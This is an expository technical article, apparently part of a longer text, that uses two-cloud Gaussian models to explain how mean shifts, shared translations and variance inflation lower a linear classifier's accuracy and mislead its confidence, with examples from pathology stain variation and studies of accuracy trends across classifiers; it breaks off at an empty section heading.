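# How shifts in mean and variance reduce classifier accuracy: Gaussian models of out-of-distribution data

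## Classifiers, Gaussian data and what counts as a shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In pathology, the input might be a small photograph of tissue, and the classes "tumour" and "no tumour". Developers fit the program to many examples labelled with the right answer, then run it on unlabelled tissue, which often comes from another hospital and looks different. Laboratories colour tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) lists staining protocol, reagent concentration, batch and scanner among the factors that change how the stained tissue looks. In one widely used dataset, slides from one hospital have a pink cast and those from another are closer to purple (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,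 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

That dataset, Camelyon17, has a standard version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for such changes. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel image patch of lymph node tissue, labelled by whether it contains tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Some classifiers still work reasonably well on these patches, while the accuracy of others falls to chance.

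Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the predicted label matches the true one. It is measured on data from some distribution, which specifies how often each combination of input and label occurs. The training examples come from the training distribution, D, and the examples used for grading come from the test distribution. If the test distribution is also D, the test is in-distribution (ID). An ID test should still use new examples, because a classifier can memorise the ones it trained on. If the test distribution is a different distribution, D′, with the same set of labels, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD). D′ can differ from D only in the proportions of each kind of input, as in some *WILDS* cases where every kind of test input also appeared in training.

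*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) quotes a general result from older theory that a classifier's accuracies on D and D′ differ by at most a distance between the two distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one event. This bound is correct but often useless. If one hospital's slides are nearly all pink and the other's nearly all purple, the event "this slide is pink" already puts the distance close to 1, and a bound of 1 allows any accuracy. To calculate how far accuracy falls, one has to assume something about the shape of the data, usually that each class forms a Gaussian cloud.

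### The Gaussian, Φ and the probit

A one-dimensional Gaussian, or normal, distribution is a bell curve determined by its mean and variance. The mean is the curve's centre, and the variance is the average squared distance from that centre. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation σ, which measures the curve's width. An image is a long list of numbers, so a Gaussian model of images has a mean vector μ, with one entry per coordinate, and a covariance matrix Σ, which gives the variance in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. A Gaussian is isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction. Its covariance matrix is then σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and its samples form a round cloud.

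Any weighted sum of the coordinates of a Gaussian vector x, written θᵀx, is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean θᵀμ and variance θᵀΣθ. Most of the later analysis relies on this property, because it lets us study a weighted sum of any number of pixels using a single bell curve.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. Suppose the brightness of a set of photographs is Gaussian with mean 120 and standard deviation 15. A brightness of 135 is one standard deviation above the mean, so Φ(1), or 84.1%, of the photographs are darker than that. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so it takes a percentage and returns the corresponding z.

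| Probit z | Φ(z), read as an accuracy |
|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

On the probit scale, the distance from 50% to 84.1% is the same as the distance from 84.1% to 97.7%, though the first gap is 34 percentage points and the second is less than 14. Miller and colleagues probit-transformed accuracies before comparing them, partly because a quantity bounded between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range.

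### Two classes as two clouds

The model that recurs throughout this subject has two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, each turning up half the time. Given the label, the input follows

x | y ~ N(yμ, σ²I).

The data form two round clouds of equal width, centred at μ and −μ. Miller and colleagues wanted the simplest model that still reproduces some of the behaviour of real data, and they say it is not meant to describe photographs.

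A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum, sign(θᵀx). The weights θ define a flat boundary through the origin, and every point on one side gets the label +1. Adding a threshold, sign(θᵀx − b), allows the boundary to shift away from the origin. Accuracy depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the distance of a class mean from the boundary divided by the standard deviation perpendicular to the boundary. Without a threshold, this ratio is θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, and the accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖)).

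Rules of this kind go back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, used the length and width of sepals and petals from 150 iris flowers of three species. He looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that maximized the difference between two species' means relative to the standard deviation within a species. In the two-cloud model, this ratio is twice the signal-to-noise ratio, because the gap between the means spans both sides of the boundary. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, credits the approach to Barnard and Fairfield Smith as well as to his own paper.

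Fisher's ratio does not require normally distributed data. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, points out that Fisher set up the problem without assuming any distribution, and added normality when he wanted the error rate. Means and variances are still enough to choose a sensible boundary, but calculating the error rate from them also requires assuming the shape of the distribution. Normality was a fair assumption for the irises, as Mardia found no significant departure from it in the skewness (lopsidedness) or kurtosis (weight of the tails) of any of the three species. Raw images should not be expected to fit a normal distribution as well.

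### Moving and widening the clouds

In this setting a distribution shift is a change in the means, the spread or both. Miller and colleagues write it as

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where Δ is a direction of length 1 that they draw at random, and α, β and γ are positive numbers.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Under an orange street lamp, the reds and greens look more alike, so the two class means move towards each other, which corresponds to α below 1. If the ripe tomatoes in the new photographs sit in crates while the unripe ones still hang on the vine, the classes also differ in background, which they did not in the training data. The βΔ term represents this new difference. Because the means are μ′ and −μ′, both terms shift the two classes in opposite directions.

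A mean shift can also move both classes in the same direction by the same amount. If the photographer overexposes every picture, each pixel value rises by roughly the same amount, whichever tomato is in the picture. The symmetric formula has no term for this shared translation, so the model needs another vector, c: x | y ~ N(yμ + c, σ²I). The clouds are as far apart as before, but both have moved relative to the fixed boundary. Changing the threshold to b = θᵀc would repair all of the damage, whereas no change of threshold could repair the damage from the lamp.

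Variance inflation, γ greater than 1, is what happens in a dim room, where the camera's sensor adds grain. The average picture of a ripe tomato hardly changes but individual pictures scatter more widely around it. Independent noise adds its variance to the variance already there, so noise as strong as the original spread doubles σ² and gives γ = √2, about 1.41. (Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, and equal noise on every pixel then changes the shape of the cloud as well as its size.)

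Real shifts mix these changes, as differences in tissue staining show. Schoenpflug and colleagues convert each pixel to optical density, the negative logarithm of the fraction of light that gets through, and model that density as an amount of hematoxylin times one colour vector plus an amount of eosin times another, with a small remainder. In the idealised case where a laboratory stains everything k times as densely, every optical density is multiplied by k. The class means end up k times as far apart and each class spreads k times as wide, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. But the midpoint between the classes also moves, because it was not at zero density, and the old threshold is now in the wrong place. The loss of accuracy therefore comes entirely from the shared translation.

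Medical papers often report AUC instead of accuracy, which can hide the effect of a shift. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A shared translation adds the same amount, θᵀc, to every score of a linear classifier, so the ranking and the AUC do not change, while accuracy at a fixed threshold falls. Schoenpflug and colleagues ran 306 classifiers for a genetic feature of bowel tumours on the same patients' slides, digitally recoloured to imitate four staining conditions. The difference in AUC between the best and worst condition ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, depending on the classifier. These figures isolate the effect of stain, but they may not reflect the effect of a pure translation. Shifts of roughly this kind do seem to occur. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness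 and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which scanning identical slides on different devices altered the calibration of the predicted probabilities even where AUC barely changed, although other shifts could also produce that pattern.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

An older way to sort shifts in machine learning is by which part of the distribution changes. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) gives the proportion of each label, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input.

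In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The usual example, also given in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In label shift, the class proportions P(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), does not. This happens when a tumour classifier trained on half tumours and half healthy tissue is used in a screening programme where one patch in twenty is a tumour. The Camelyon17 benchmark rules out label shift by keeping the classes balanced in both training and test sets. In concept shift, P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes, as when a hospital revises its definition of a tumour and relabels the same slides.

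It is tempting to file the Gaussian shifts under covariate shift, since all they seem to do is move inputs around. A short calculation shows why that is wrong. Dividing the density of one cloud by the density of the other gives

P(y = +1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μᵀx/σ²)).

The probability of a label given an input depends on the means and the variance, so changing them generally changes that probability for the same input. In one dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 1, an input at x = 1 belongs to class +1 with probability 88%. Doubling the standard deviation lowers this to 62%. Shifting both class means one unit to the right instead puts x = 1 exactly halfway between them, which lowers the probability to 50%.

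After the widening, the best possible rule is still the sign of μᵀx, so the problem itself has become harder and no other classifier could do better. The slide moves the best rule, so a new classifier could make fewer errors than the old one.

Some shifts are exceptions and fall into only one category. When β = 0 and α = γ², the changes to the means and the variance cancel inside the exponential, so P(y|x) stays the same and this is a pure covariate shift. Moving both clouds by the same vector perpendicular to μ also gives a pure covariate shift. If the two clouds trade places, so that μ′ = −μ, the overall distribution of inputs stays the same but the two label probabilities are swapped at every input, which is a pure concept shift. Miller and colleagues exclude this case by keeping α positive.

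The general case is better called conditional shift. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses this name for a change in P(x|y), under some constraint, with P(y) fixed. Here the constraint is that each class may only move and stretch. Without a constraint, it may be impossible to work out the new class distributions from unlabelled inputs. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) describes this difficulty and gives "location-scale" changes, which move and stretch each class, as a case where it can be overcome. But the location-scale constraint is not enough by itself, because the two clouds that traded places have only moved, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the swap. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports a related criticism, that covariate shift and label shift are each too narrow for common tasks, and studies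 a combination of the two.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divided the accuracy lost between Camelyon17 hospitals into a part due to P(x) and a part due to P(y|x), using linear classifiers on the outputs of a pretrained network, and attributed most of it to P(x). That would make the hospital case mainly covariate shift, which seems to conflict with this way of modelling the hospitals. The analysis assumes that the image determines the label, which is reasonable because pathologists label what they see. The conflict is also smaller than it seems. If colour alone distinguishes the hospitals, hardly any input could have come from both, so a single rule for P(y|x) can fit both the pink slides and the purple ones. Gaussian clouds that shift only a little overlap heavily with their original positions, so no single rule fits the data both before and after the shift.

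### Losing accuracy and detecting strange inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a related but separate problem with a large literature. The goal is to determine whether a single input came from the training distribution. If it did not, the system might decline to answer or call a human. Work on detection often includes inputs from classes absent from the training data. No prediction for these inputs could be right, so accuracy has little meaning.

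Whether a detector can notice a shift and whether the shift reduces accuracy are separate questions. If both clouds move far enough parallel to the classifier's boundary, a detector will flag nearly every input, but accuracy will stay the same. A classifier that was right 90% of the time will be right only 10% of the time if the clouds trade places, yet no detector could find that change from the inputs alone. Both kinds of study have used the hospital slides. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) trains only on healthy tissue from some of the hospitals, so a tumour is the anomaly to detect and an unfamiliar stain is a change to ignore.

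## The exact accuracy loss of one fixed classifier

The weights θ of a linear classifier stay fixed after training, while the data change. For the two-cloud model, Miller and colleagues derive the classifier's accuracy before and after a shift in a few lines of algebra, as a step toward their main theorem.

### Deriving the formula

The prediction sign(θᵀx) is right exactly when θᵀx has the same sign as the label y, so that the product yθᵀx (the margin) is positive. An input with label y is x = yμ + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise in every coordinate. Multiplying by θ and by y gives

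yθᵀx = θᵀμ + σ·yθᵀz,

because y² = 1. The term θᵀz is a weighted sum of independent standard Gaussians, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation ‖θ‖. Flipping its sign for one of the classes makes no difference, since the bell curve is symmetric. The margin is therefore a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, whichever class the input came from. The probability that it exceeds zero gives the formula stated earlier:

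accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)).

The probit of the accuracy is thus the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling all the weights doesn't change this ratio, because the factor of two cancels, so only the direction of θ matters. If θ makes an angle ω with μ, the ratio is (‖μ‖/σ)·cos ω, so the best classifier points in the direction of μ. If that classifier has a ratio of 2, one tilted by 45 degrees has a ratio of 1.41, and its accuracy is 92.1% instead of 97.7%.

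When the variance differs between directions, the same steps give an accuracy of Φ(θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ)). The spread of the data affects accuracy only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so more spread along the boundary leaves accuracy unchanged.

Unless stated otherwise, the examples below start from a classifier that points along μ and has a ratio of 2. The two class means then lie on opposite sides of the boundary, each two standard deviations away, and the classifier gets 97.7% of inputs right.

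### Wider clouds and closer means

Putting μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ into the formula gives the accuracy after the shift:

Φ( (α/γ) · θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ ).

If only the variance increases (α = 1 and β = 0), the accuracy is Φ(2/γ), which is 84.1% when the standard deviation doubles and 69.1% when it quadruples. It approaches 50% from above as γ grows. Shrinking the class separation to α = 0.7 with the spread unchanged lowers the ratio to 1.4 and the accuracy to 91.9%. If the spread also doubles, the ratio falls to 0.7 and the accuracy to 75.8%.

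Together the two changes multiply the probit by α/γ. This factor does not depend on θ, which is why the model predicts a linear trend across many classifiers. The same factor costs different classifiers very different amounts of accuracy, though. For γ = 2:

| Ratio before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 1.9 |
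| 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 93.3% | 6.5 | 49 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 2.3 | about 720 |

The better classifiers lose fewer points, but their errors multiply far more, so whether they look more robust depends on which column is compared. Their errors multiply more because a Gaussian tail thins out so quickly. Serov, Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures*, bound the best possible error rate for well-separated clouds by an exponential, which is ½exp(−r²/2) for two equally likely classes and a ratio of r. Doubling the standard deviation divides the exponent by four, so an error rate that was tiny because of a large exponent grows by the largest factor.

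The βΔ term can raise or lower the ratio, depending on the direction of Δ, so a shift can improve the accuracy of a classifier that was not trained for it. θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is the cosine of the angle between Δ and the weights θ. If β is one standard deviation, a cosine of −0.5 lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5 and the accuracy to 93.3%, while a cosine of +0.5 raises the accuracy to 99.4%.

A small shift can reduce accuracy substantially if it points directly against a classifier's weights. Miller and colleagues simulated such a shift for one chosen classifier, using 100,000 coordinates and a class mean of length 1. Their settings imply that the class mean moved by 0.015, which is nearly half a standard deviation (σ was about 0.032) and enough to lower a classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to about 94%. The same simulations also used shifts in random directions that were more than thirty times as long. A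 typical shift of this kind moves the mean by only about 0.05 standard deviations along any particular θ, because in so many dimensions almost all of a random shift runs parallel to the classifier's boundary.

γ is a single number only when noise increases the spread by the same factor in every direction that matters. Compare two classifiers that each rely on one coordinate. In the first coordinate, the class means are at ±2 with standard deviation 1, and in the second they are at ±0.2 with standard deviation 0.1. Both classifiers have a ratio of 2, so they have the same ID accuracy. If we add independent noise of standard deviation 1 to every coordinate, the first classifier's spread grows by a factor of 1.41 and its accuracy falls to 92.1%. The second classifier's spread grows about tenfold and its accuracy falls to 57.9%, not much better than guessing.

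### Both classes moving the same way

A shared translation breaks the symmetry that made the margin the same for both classes. Let the translation move every input by c standard deviations perpendicular to the boundary, so that class +1 gets closer to the boundary and class −1 gets further away. The mean of class +1 is now 2 − c standard deviations on its correct side, and the mean of class −1 is 2 + c on its own. If the spread has also grown by γ, the two classes have accuracies Φ((2 − c)/γ) and Φ((2 + c)/γ). With equal numbers of each, the overall accuracy is

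½Φ((2 − c)/γ) + ½Φ((2 + c)/γ).

Here c counts the original standard deviations, from before any widening.

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression, written as an error rate, for a case where the test data are fixed and the threshold is wrong because the training set included shifted data. Accuracy depends only on the distance between the threshold and the data, so moving the threshold is equivalent to moving the test data. If a quarter of the training data come from a hospital whose slides are shifted by two standard deviations, the learned threshold is off by half a standard deviation on average. Ignoring sampling noise in the threshold, accuracy on the other hospital's slides would then be 96.3%.

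| Translation c | Spread γ | Class that moved closer | Class that moved away | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 100.0% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 30.9% | 99.4% | 65.1% |

For small translations, the gain in one class nearly offsets the loss in the other, and the remaining loss grows with the square of the distance. Moving both classes half a standard deviation in the same direction lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, whereas moving each class half a standard deviation towards the other lowers it by 4.4. As the translation gets larger, accuracy falls towards a floor at which one class is classified entirely correctly and the other entirely incorrectly. A translation parallel to the boundary has c = 0 and does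 not change accuracy, whatever its length.

A translation of c = 1 alone lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, and an inflation of γ = 2 alone lowers it by 13.6. Together they lower it by 16.5 points, less than the sum of 19.3, because the same distance is fewer standard deviations in a wider distribution.

In the rows with c = 3, a larger spread can raise accuracy. The mean of one class has crossed the boundary, so its ratio is −1 and the classifier gets only 15.9% of that class right. Doubling the spread raises this to 30.9%, because more of the class falls on the correct side. The other class loses little accuracy, so overall accuracy rises from 57.9% to 65.1%. It peaks at 66.2% when γ is about 2.7. Adding noise to the inputs would therefore improve this classifier, because it would make the systematic errors on one class less consistent. This is not a recommendation to add noise.

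When the classes are unbalanced, a translation can also leave overall accuracy almost unchanged even though the classifier misses many more cases of the rare class. Suppose one tissue patch in twenty contains a tumour, and a change of scanner shifts all the data by c = 2, so that the tumour class is centred on the threshold. The classifier now misses half the tumours, but its overall accuracy is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 100%, or 97.5%, against 97.7% before. If the data shift by the same amount in the other direction, half the healthy patches are misclassified and accuracy drops to 52.5%.

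### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

To separate the loss due to an outdated classifier from the loss due to a harder problem, compare the old classifier with the best possible rule for the new data. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, use the standard name for that rule, the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable label at every input. Its error rate is the Bayes error. Write best′ for the Bayes classifier's accuracy on the shifted data. For a classifier that was optimal before the shift,

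accuracy lost = (old accuracy − best′) + (best′ − new accuracy).

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss, and the second is what a better rule could win back.

For two equally likely classes in one dimension, the Bayes error is the area where the classes' bell curves overlap when each is drawn at half its height (*Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, 2020). Shifting both curves sideways by the same amount doesn't change this area, while widening them or moving them closer together increases it.

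Theisen and colleagues prove a more general version of the first fact: no invertible change of the inputs alters the Bayes error. A translation is invertible, since subtracting the vector undoes it, so the loss from a shared translation is entirely avoidable. At c = 2 the old classifier gets 75.0%, and recentring the data brings it back to 97.7%. If the classes are balanced, this does not even take labels, because the average of the new inputs estimates the translation. (Deep networks can do something similar by re-estimating the means and variances in their inner layers.)

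Recentring can reduce accuracy when the classes are unbalanced. In the derivation by De Silva and colleagues, the best threshold is the midpoint of the two class means, with a correction for the class proportions. If one patch in twenty is a tumour, the average of all inputs lies 1.8 standard deviations from that midpoint, close to the centre of the healthy class. Recentring on this average when there has been no translation cuts the accuracy from 97.7% to 60.0%, mostly by classifying healthy tissue as cancerous.

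Equal isotropic inflation, by contrast, leaves the best boundary where it was. At γ = 2 the best possible accuracy is 84.1%, which the old classifier already achieves, so retraining on labelled examples from the new distribution would gain nothing. Nor would retraining recover any of the accuracy lost when the separation shrinks to α = 0.7 and accuracy falls to 91.9%. Better measurements could still help. If the extra spread is sensor noise that differs from one photograph to the next, averaging three photographs of the same tomato removes two thirds of the added variance and raises accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%.

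Theisen and colleagues used this kind of loss to make image datasets of adjustable difficulty. They fitted a model that generates images by passing Gaussian noise through an invertible network, so the Bayes error of the images equals that of the underlying Gaussians. By multiplying the Gaussian covariance by τ², they made easier and harder synthetic versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained new networks on each version, and some, but not all, came very close to the best possible accuracy. Scaling the covariance widens the distribution in the model's latent space rather than in pixel space, so it does not correspond to camera grain.

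The loss from a mean shift in a new direction can have both an avoidable and an unavoidable part, even when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose μ has length 2σ, and the shift moves the two class means 2σ in opposite directions, at right angles to μ. The old classifier doesn't use the new direction, so its accuracy stays at 97.7%. Because the classes are now further apart, a rule that used both directions would reach 99.8%. The avoidable part of the loss is therefore 2.1 points, and the unavoidable part is −2.1 points because the problem became easier.

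What if only one class widens? Let the means be at ±2, with standard deviation 1 for one class and 2 for the other. The old boundary at 0 gives ½Φ(2) + ½Φ(1), or 90.9%. Setting the two densities equal now produces a quadratic equation, and *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (2019) notes that the best classifier for two one-dimensional Gaussians can therefore have two boundaries, where a linear classifier has one. With the narrow class on the left, the equation is

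3x² + 20x + 6.45 = 0,

and its roots are about −0.34 and −6.33. The best rule assigns everything between them to the narrow class and everything else to the wide class, including points on the far left, where the narrow curve has died away faster than the wide one. All this raises the accuracy only from 90.9% to 91.5%. Nearly all of the gain comes from moving the main boundary a third of a standard deviation, since almost no data lie beyond −6.33. Of the 6.8 points lost, then, about 6.2 are unavoidable.

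That conclusion does not carry over to images. Suppose the inputs have another 100 coordinates in which both classes have mean 0, and the same class doubles its standard deviation there too. The sum of the squares of these coordinates averages 100 for the narrow class and 400 for the wide one, with little overlap. A quadratic rule could separate the classes almost perfectly from this sum alone, while the old linear classifier would still be 90.9% accurate, so the entire loss would be avoidable. Exact figures are harder to get here. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives a formula for the one-dimensional case but reports no known formula for Gaussians with different covariances in general.

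### Why confidence misleads

Many classifiers output a probability along with a label. The probability of the predicted label is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the inputs where its confidence is 90%. In the Gaussian model, average confidence can be a very poor estimate of accuracy on new data, which matters to developers who have no labels for that data and may monitor confidence instead.

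It is easiest to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of class +1 divided by the probability of class −1. By the earlier formula for P(y = +1 | x), the correct log-odds before the shift are 2μᵀx/σ². Suppose the classifier has learned this exactly. After a shift with β = 0, the correct log-odds are

2αμᵀx/(γ²σ²),

which is α/γ² times the old value. The old classifier continues to output the old value. With γ = 2, an input to which it assigns log-odds of 4, or a confidence of 98.2%, has true log-odds of 1, and the prediction is right with probability 73.1%.

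The shift affects confidence through γ², but it affects the probit of accuracy only through γ. Inputs appear further from the boundary than they should because the data are more spread out, and the classifier also divides by a variance that is too small.

To get the average confidence, use an identity from Khandale (2026), in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*: one minus the mean confidence is the average of 1/(1 + e^|ℓ|), where ℓ is the log-odds that the classifier outputs. This holds for any two-class classifier and any data. Averaging over the shifted clouds numerically gives:

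| Shift | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| γ = 2 | 84.1% | 95.8% |
| γ = 4 | 69.1% | 97.0% |
| α = 0.5 | 84.1% | 91.7% |

At γ = 2, accuracy is down 13.6 points and mean confidence is down 1.9. At γ = 4, accuracy has fallen further but confidence has risen again, because only inputs near the boundary get low confidence, and once the clouds are wide enough, widening them further moves more inputs away from the boundary than towards it. In this example, mean confidence never drops below about 95.8%, however wide the clouds become. Halving the class separation lowers accuracy as much as doubling the spread does, but lowers mean confidence three times as much.

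The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T. For these shifts, T = γ²/α makes the probabilities exactly right. At γ = 2 that means dividing by 4, after which the mean confidence is 84.1%, equal to the accuracy. The accuracy does not improve, because dividing by a positive number never changes which label is more probable. Khandale varied T for networks on eight two-class image tasks. On the task of telling animals from artefacts, the mean confidence ranged from 81.0% to 99.9% while the test error stayed at 1.45%. A shared translation needs a different correction because it adds a constant to the true log-odds instead of rescaling them.

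Like the earlier analysis of the hospital slides, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits an accuracy loss into parts due to changes in P(x) and in P(y|x). It compares the two distributions on inputs they share. A simplified version for γ = 2 takes two steps. With the new inputs but the old label probabilities, the error would be one minus the mean confidence, so it rises from 2.3% to 4.2%. Switching to the new label probabilities raises it to 15.9%. Most of the loss therefore falls under P(y|x), but none of the loss is avoidable, so collecting new labels and retraining would not reduce it. The split shows what changed, but a separate calculation is needed to establish whether a new classifier would help.

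Real networks show the same gap between confidence and accuracy. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to sort photographs into broad categories such as "dog" or "fungus" and tested them on kinds of dog or fungus that were absent from the training data. On the largest of their datasets, with 25 categories, the accuracy of one standard network fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. They then corrupted images of the familiar kinds, with noise or blur for example, until accuracy fell by the same amount. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images but by only 9.9 points on the unfamiliar kinds.

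In the Gaussian model, widening the classes reduces confidence only a little relative to the accuracy lost, so unfamiliar kinds look more like widening, and corruption looks more like classes moving closer together. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Su and colleagues did not measure class means or spreads. Noise need not affect a deep network's output the way it affects the pixels, so corruption may not resemble widening even though one might expect pixel noise to increase variance.

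They also found that confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones less well. The probability that a right prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most of the datasets. The Gaussian model also produces such a fall. Increasing γ from 1 to 2 lowers this probability from 0.96 to 0.80, although ranking inputs by their distance from the boundary is still the best ranking available. At least part of such a fall may therefore reflect a harder problem rather than a second, separate failure.

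A developer who sets T in advance has to trade calibration on ID data against calibration on shifted data. Tuning T on ID data gives T = 1 in the model, which leaves confidence on the shifted data unchanged. Setting T = 4 corrects the confidence on the shifted data, but lowers mean confidence on the ID data to about 85%, while accuracy there is still 97.7%. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found this trade-off on several of eight real tasks, including the hospital slides. For single networks, the most reliable way to improve calibration under shift was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the tuning data, about a tenth as many as the ID images, but this often made calibration worse on ID data. Networks that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift whichever method was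 used, and the Gaussian model with one fixed temperature does not explain this.

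## Theorems on how many classifiers lose accuracy together

Researchers who study a shift usually test many classifiers on it and plot each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. The points often lie close to a straight line. The formula for a single classifier does not by itself explain this trend, because it allows two classifiers with the same ID accuracy to lose very different amounts.

### A single scale of difficulty

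In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes), by repeating the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. To illustrate how this could happen, they proposed a model that describes each image only by its difficulty τ. The difficulties in a test set follow a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². (Here μ and σ describe difficulty, not the class clouds.) A classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), so it is right half the time when the difficulty equals its skill and 84.1% of the time when the image is one unit easier.

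To get the accuracy on a whole test set, note that Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian Z falls below s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ falls below s. The sum Z + τ is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1) ).

Now take two test sets, with difficulties N(μ₁, σ₁²) and N(μ₂, σ₂²). Solving the first accuracy for s and substituting the result into the second gives

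probit₂ = u·probit₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

Skill no longer appears in the equation, so every classifier lies on the same line. The slope depends only on the two variances. The intercept comes mainly from the difference in mean difficulty, and the new variance only rescales that difference.

Suppose both test sets have σ = 1 and the new images are half a unit harder on average. The slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.35, so a classifier with 84.1% accuracy drops to 74.1% and one with 97.7% drops to 95.0%. The gap between them grows from 13.6 to 20.9 points. Recht and colleagues saw this pattern on both benchmarks, where each one-point gain on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. In the model, this happens even if the better classifiers have no special robustness. If the mean difficulty stays the same and σ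 rises from 1 to 2 instead, the slope is 0.63. The two classifiers drop to 73.6% and 89.7%, while one with 15.9% accuracy rises to 26.4% because the new test set has more images that are easy enough for it.

Recht and colleagues warned against treating this as the true explanation, and they chose Φ partly because it simplifies the algebra. Miller and colleagues point out that it is unclear what difficulty corresponds to in an image. One clue is that the classifiers did worse on images that fewer crowd workers had selected as examples of their class.

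A more serious objection is that better classifiers sometimes do worse on individual images. In the model this is impossible, because Φ(s − τ) increases with s whatever τ is, so a more skilled classifier must do better on every image and no choice of test set could produce a falling trend. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tracked how often networks got each image right during training, and found that on some images this fell as overall accuracy rose. One photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a soccer ball, which only the better networks recognised, and this led them away from the right answer. Ambiguous or wrong labels explain some of these cases but not all. Kaplun and colleagues then selected 1,000 such images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Among standard networks, a 20-point gain on the CIFAR-10 test set was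 accompanied by a drop of nearly 20 points on the selected images.

They selected these images for this property, so the result does not mean that natural shifts often reverse the trend. It does mean that one number per image is too few. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a clean line for a whole test set can result from averaging over very different kinds of OOD examples.

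Such images can occur in the two-cloud model because some inputs of class +1 land, by chance, on the wrong side of the best possible boundary. The best classifier gets all of these inputs wrong, while one with random weights gets about half of them right, so accuracy on them falls as classifiers improve.

### A random shift of two clouds

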